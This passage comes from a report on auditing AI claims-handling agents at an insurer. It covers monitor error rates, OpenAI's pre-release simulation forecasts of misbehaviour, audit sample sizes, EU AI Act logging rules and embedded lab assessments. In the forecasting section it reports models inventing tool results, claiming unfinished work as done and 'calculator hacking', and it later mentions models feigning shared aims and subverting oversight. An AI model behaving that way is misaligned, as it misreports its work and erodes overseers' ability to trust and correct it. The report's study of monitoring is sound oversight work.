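Using the same monitor for every application doesn't make their fault rates comparable either. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured one judge's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, the judge scored 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. Correcting both models' results with the same error rates can make the better model appear worse with high confidence. At the insurer,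 suppose that motor and travel claims both have a fault rate of 0.1%, but the monitor's specificity is 99.2% for motor and 99.0% for travel. If the auditor measures specificity only on motor claims and uses that figure for both, travel appears to have a fault rate of 0.32%, about three times that of motor.

Changes during the audit period cause the same problem. If the provider updates the model on the 15th and the fault rate goes from 0.05% to 0.15%, the month's average of 0.1% describes neither model. The monitor's error rates may change too, because the new model writes differently. OpenAI's data suggest splitting the period at each update isn't enough. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tracked kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT week by week. For the typical kind, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than it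 changed from one model to the next. Changes to ChatGPT's instructions may explain some of this. The insurer should therefore record the date of every change to the model, prompt or monitor, and sample sessions from every week.

### Forecasts that can be checked

The same research offers the best evidence that fault rates are stable enough to predict. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, published on 16 June 2026, describes how to estimate how often a new model will misbehave before anyone uses it. OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes identifying details, cuts each one off after a user message, and has the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then labels the replies. After the release, the same grader labels real conversations, and OpenAI compares the two rates of misbehavior.

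Williams and colleagues tested this on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as inventing the results of a tool or claiming to have finished work that wasn't done. Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. Among 13 kinds of forbidden content whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change for 12, while OpenAI's standard tests, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, did so for 7.

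For GPT-5.4, the method was no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, though it did better in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed substantially. Its worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the large errors arose because the simulated environment differed from the real one. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team improved its simulation after GPT-5.4's release but froze the final forecasts before looking at the results.

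A close match between forecast and outcome is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same grader produced both figures. If the grader misses half of all invented tool results in both the simulation and real use, the forecast will still look accurate. The experiment therefore tests whether the second auditor agrees with the first more than whether either is right. It also covers only one reply at a time, while many of the insurer's faults develop over several steps.

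Agents are harder to simulate because a new model may call a tool that the old one didn't, so there is no saved result to return. OpenAI's team had another model generate plausible results, giving it access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, and a database of past tool calls. The team tested this on 120,000 sessions from OpenAI staff's coding agents. A model asked to tell real sessions from simulated ones picked the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. When the simulating model didn't have those resources, the figure was 11.6%.

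The insurer is better placed here than most companies because its agents mainly read from a policy database it controls. Before moving to a new model, it could rerun 100,000 of last month's sessions against a copy of the database from that month, with letters and payments switched off. At a fault rate of 1 in 1,000, the sessions would contain about 100 faults. That rate is far above 1 in 200,000 messages, the lowest OpenAI says its method can measure. If the forecast were off by a factor of 1.5, a true rate of 0.10% would appear as 0.07% or 0.15%. That is accurate enough for the insurer to identify and reject a model that would wrongly refuse ten times as many claims, but not to certify that the rate is below 0.2%.

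An outside auditor without the company's records can make a less accurate estimate from public conversations. When Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. Hiding the model's written reasoning from the grader increased the error for dishonest behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. For estimating rates, as opposed to explaining a single decision, access to the raw reasoning may matter less than access to the company's own sessions.

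### Questions and sample sizes

The table gives the number of sessions people would have to read to answer some questions the board might ask. It assumes a true fault rate of 0.1%, a monitor that catches 90% of faults, complete records and readers who make no mistakes. Each sample has at least an 80% chance of settling the question. The last row assumes that the fault in question never happens.

| Question | Sessions to read | Hours at ten minutes each |
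|---|---|---|
| Is the company's fault rate below 0.5%? | 1,300 | 220 |
| Is it below 0.2%? | 9,700 | 1,600 |
| Is it below 1% in each of the 40 applications? | 19,000 (475 in each) | 3,200 |
| Did it double from 0.1% to 0.2% after an update? | 47,000 (half before, half after) | 7,800 |
| Does the monitor catch at least 80% of faults? | 63,500 unflagged, plus all flagged | 10,600, plus 1,800 |
| Is a particular fault rarer than 1 in 100,000? | 300,000 | 50,000 |

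Ten people working full time can read about 9,000 sessions a month, or 27,000 a quarter. A quarterly audit could therefore answer any of the first three questions. An insurer that wanted to know only whether its agents were broadly sound could answer the first in a week.

The insurer can notice a doubling in faults with much less effort by counting the flags its handlers have confirmed. If these rise from 450 in the first half of the month to 900 in the second, chance can't explain the increase. The auditor then has to rule out that the monitor simply got better at catching faults in the new model's sessions. Testing the monitor on a few hundred planted faults before and after the update would help.

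Some questions can be answered without a sample. If its records are complete, the insurer can use a fixed rule to count every refusal that relied on an expired policy. Each fault that can be turned into such a rule leaves the readers with one fewer kind to look for. Disputes over "reasonable care" will probably be among the last that a rule can settle.

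## Who could vouch for an audit, and what does the law require?

The insurer's internal audit team may be able to tell the board that, with 95% confidence, fewer than 1 in 500 of last quarter's sessions contained a serious fault. A regulator or a customer's lawyer has less reason to believe that finding, because the team works for the company it examined. Either would want an outsider to sign the conclusion, as an accounting firm signs its opinion on a company's accounts.

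### What an auditor needs before signing

Accountants have a general standard, ISAE 3000, for signing conclusions about matters other than past financial information. It allows them to accept such work only if suitable criteria exist. Among other things, different practitioners applying the criteria must be able to reach reasonably consistent results. Accounting standards supply the criteria for company accounts, but the equivalents for AI are much less developed. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of auditing AI companies is premature, because the companies don't make standardised, checkable claims and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to escape human control.

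The insurer's problem is easier. Its policy wordings and insurance law are enough to settle the kitchen claim. For disputes over "reasonable care", it would have to build a file of decided cases and give it to the auditor before anyone starts reading.

The auditor also needs complete records, with some evidence of completeness from outside the insurer. A financial auditor can confirm a bank balance by writing to the bank and having it reply directly. An auditor of claims agents could get the model provider's bill the same way to check the insurer's records. If important evidence is missing, a financial auditor signs with an exception or, in bad cases, declines to give an opinion. An auditor of claims agents should have the same choice, and an acceptable exception might read "We could not examine travel claims, because 11 days of logs are missing."

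The auditor, not the insurer, has to choose the sessions. The insurer can first send the auditor a hash of all the session records, so that nobody can change the list afterward without being detected. The auditor draws random session numbers only after receiving the hash, then asks for those records.

This work takes people who have settled claims, a statistician and someone who knows how language models fail, and no single profession has all of these skills. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) asks evaluators of the company's models to understand how tests can mislead, for example when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. It also asks them to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally.

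Financial auditors would fail a strict version of that last test, because the companies they audit pay them. To compensate, the law bars auditors from owning shares in their clients, restricts the consulting they can sell to them, and in the EU makes insurers change audit firm, normally after ten years at most. Auditors of AI reasoning have no comparable rules. Their tools would also need some independence, since a monitor built on the same model as the claims agents may share the agents' mistakes.

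### Testing controls and testing decisions

The insurer may already buy a security attestation, and its board may assume that this covers the agents. The usual kind in the United States is a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines a company's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months.

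A control might require that "a claims handler reviews every flagged refusal within two working days". The accountant draws 25 flagged refusals, finds that all 25 were reviewed on time, and reports no exceptions. The accountant does not test whether the handlers decided correctly. If no monitor flagged the kitchen claim, it could not have been in the sample. SOC 2's optional category for accurate processing could cover more, but the company would still have to define accuracy for a claims decision.

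Certification under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, has a similar limit. It requires documented monitoring processes (Gauci, 2026, *Monitoring AI Systems In Production*), but a company can have those and still not know its fault rate.

Control tests are much more useful when the control checks decisions. If a program is meant to block every refusal made under an expired wording, an accountant can feed it such refusals and see whether it blocks them. That would be better evidence about the kind of fault in the kitchen claim than several thousand letters.

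Two US bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, asked for more than controls in 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7. They told banks to have people independent of a model's developers challenge its design, monitor it in use and compare its forecasts with what happened. They expected the same for purchased models. If a vendor kept the workings secret, the bank was to rely more on its own tests of the outputs.

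The insurer could copy most of that. But a bank eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, while the insurer isn't told whether it was right to refuse a claim. SR 11-7 also defined a model as something that produces quantitative estimates, and a refusal letter is not a quantitative estimate.

### The EU's rules on logs

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk. Four of its articles matter here.

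| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider of the system | Build it so that it can record events automatically throughout its life |
| 19 | Provider of the system | Keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and normally at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system according to its instructions, report risks and serious incidents, and keep the logs under its control, again normally for at least six months |
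| 72 | Provider of the system | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan |

The Act defines "provider" more broadly than this report has so far. The term includes anyone who develops an AI system and puts it into service under their own name, even for their own use. An insurer that builds a claims agent on a rented model is therefore both the provider and the deployer of the agent. The company that supplies the underlying general-purpose model, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, is the provider of that model and has separate duties.

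The high-risk list in the Act's Annex III covers uses such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. For insurance, it includes only risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health cover. The list therefore covers an agent that sets the price of a health policy but not one that refuses a household claim, so Articles 12, 19, 26 and 72 would not have required any log entries about the flooded kitchen claim.

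The rules also do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for Annex III systems on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act a few days earlier. The new date is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, it is 2 August 2028. The amending regulation cites delays in technical standards and national arrangements as reasons compliance had become a heavier burden than expected.

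None of the four articles mentions written reasoning. Article 12 requires systems to record "events" that help to identify risks, support the provider's monitoring after release, and let the deployer monitor the system in use. It sets minimum contents for these logs only when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Those logs must include at least when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. A lawyer could argue that a claims agent's reasoning is an event relevant to risk, but the argument seems weak because Article 12 also covers credit-scoring models that write no reasoning.

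The Act also requires the insurer to keep only those logs "under its control". The raw reasoning stays on the model provider's computers, so a duty to keep logs wouldn't give the insurer access to it. As a financial institution, the insurer can meet Article 26's monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in EU financial services law.

Companies usually show that they comply with such rules by following technical standards. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on AI logging, had reached its final draft, and that a European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was out for comment. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging (ISO/IEC FDIS 24970)* describes the international standard as covering the logging of "events", the word Article 12 also uses. The European standard is planned for publication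 on 30 May 2027 (iTeh Standards, *prEN 18229-1*), and the European edition of the international one on 14 June 2027 (iTeh Standards, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*). If both are published on time, companies will have about six months to adapt.

Gauci points out that Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after release, but NIST's review of the field found no validated methods for doing so.

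### What assessors obtained at AI laboratories

The laboratories themselves have set the nearest precedent for an outside audit of reasoning. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, lists four organisations that will work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, set out the terms of its assessment in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, its staff can read the raw written reasoning of a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can also read many transcripts from earlier training and test runs. Their task is to judge whether OpenAI's own tests catch behaviour such as deception. OpenAI pays for computing but not for Transluce's work.

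OpenAI also approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, but it can report which requests OpenAI declined and whether redactions affected its conclusions. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.

Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in models, has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). One of the pilot's questions is whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert oversight. Under a condition quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm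 something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

Several researchers thought this fell well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objected that the assessors had narrow scopes and no access to the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

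METR has wider access at Anthropic. Six of its staff have company laptops, desks and internal tools, with roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, according to Сизов (2026) in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in categories set beforehand, such as customer data and details of model design. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

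Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider with access can evidently disagree with a company in public, but readers then have to take much of the disagreement on trust.

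In these arrangements, unlike in a financial audit, the laboratory chooses the assessor and negotiates the scope, and no published standard defines a pass. They do show that a provider can let outsiders read raw reasoning without making it public.

### Why the insurer's auditor cannot ask for the same

METR and Transluce have access because the laboratories agreed to give it. The insurer's auditor has no contract with the model provider, and the insurer's own contract probably entitles it to a summary of the reasoning at most. A provider with many thousands of business customers could hardly give on-site access to each customer's auditor.

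The AI Act does little to change this. Model providers must document their models' capabilities and limits for companies that build on them, but this documentation doesn't include the reasoning behind particular answers. For high-risk systems, the builder and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information and technical access the builder needs to comply. That gives a builder some leverage, but the parties negotiate the details, and claims agents aren't on the high-risk list. Public authorities can demand a high-risk system's logs from its provider, but private auditors can't.

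European insurers have a stronger argument under another law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. If an outside technology service supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the insurer, or an auditor it appoints, rights of access, inspection and audit. Claims handling would very likely qualify. But the law aims to keep technology secure and running, and it lets the parties agree on other forms of assurance where an inspection would affect other customers. These rights probably do not cover the raw reasoning behind one refusal.

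Financial auditors solved a similar problem when companies began to outsource their payrolls. A payroll firm hires one auditor to examine its controls, and the auditors of all its customers rely on that report. A model provider could likewise hire one assessor and grant access to the raw reasoning. The assessor would test whether the named model produced the answers, whether the token counts are right, and how often the summaries leave out the cause of a known fault. The insurer's auditor would still have to examine the claims, but would know how far to trust the summaries.

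### Should the law require reasoning logs?

The customer with the flooded kitchen already has some rights. When a machine alone makes a decision with legal or similarly serious effects, EU data protection law lets the person affected contest it and have a human review it. In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about an automated credit check that the person affected must be able to understand which of their data the system used and how. An insurer that kept no records would struggle to explain this.

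The best argument for a legal duty to keep reasoning logs is that, without one, companies have an incentive to delete them. A customer's lawyer can use a log against the company that kept it, so a careful insurer that saves its AI agents' reasoning takes on a legal risk that a careless competitor avoids by deleting everything.

Privacy is the most serious objection, because every insurer would have to keep its agents' guesses about customers' health or honesty for months. An audit may need such details, for instance to find out whether wrongful refusals mostly affect people with disabilities. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act extend to deployers a legal basis for using sensitive data to detect bias, but only in exceptional cases and where strictly necessary, so they don't give insurers general permission to keep everything.

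Cost is a weaker objection, at least for a large company. Most of the expense would come from securing the text and answering requests to see it.

False assurance is a bigger concern than cost. A judge may read a fluent paragraph about an exclusion clause and wrongly conclude that the clause caused the refusal. A duty could also make the text less accurate, because deployers would prefer models whose reasoning looks good in court, and providers would have another reason to train for that.

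A narrower duty would avoid much of this. Deployers would have to keep the documents an agent used, with their versions, and the stated grounds for every refusal. They would keep any reasoning text they received only for decisions a customer can still contest, and would label it as the model's own account.

The AI Act's six-month minimum retention period may be too short. Six months would have been long enough for the kitchen claim, but a customer who first saw a lawyer a year later could find that the record had been deleted.
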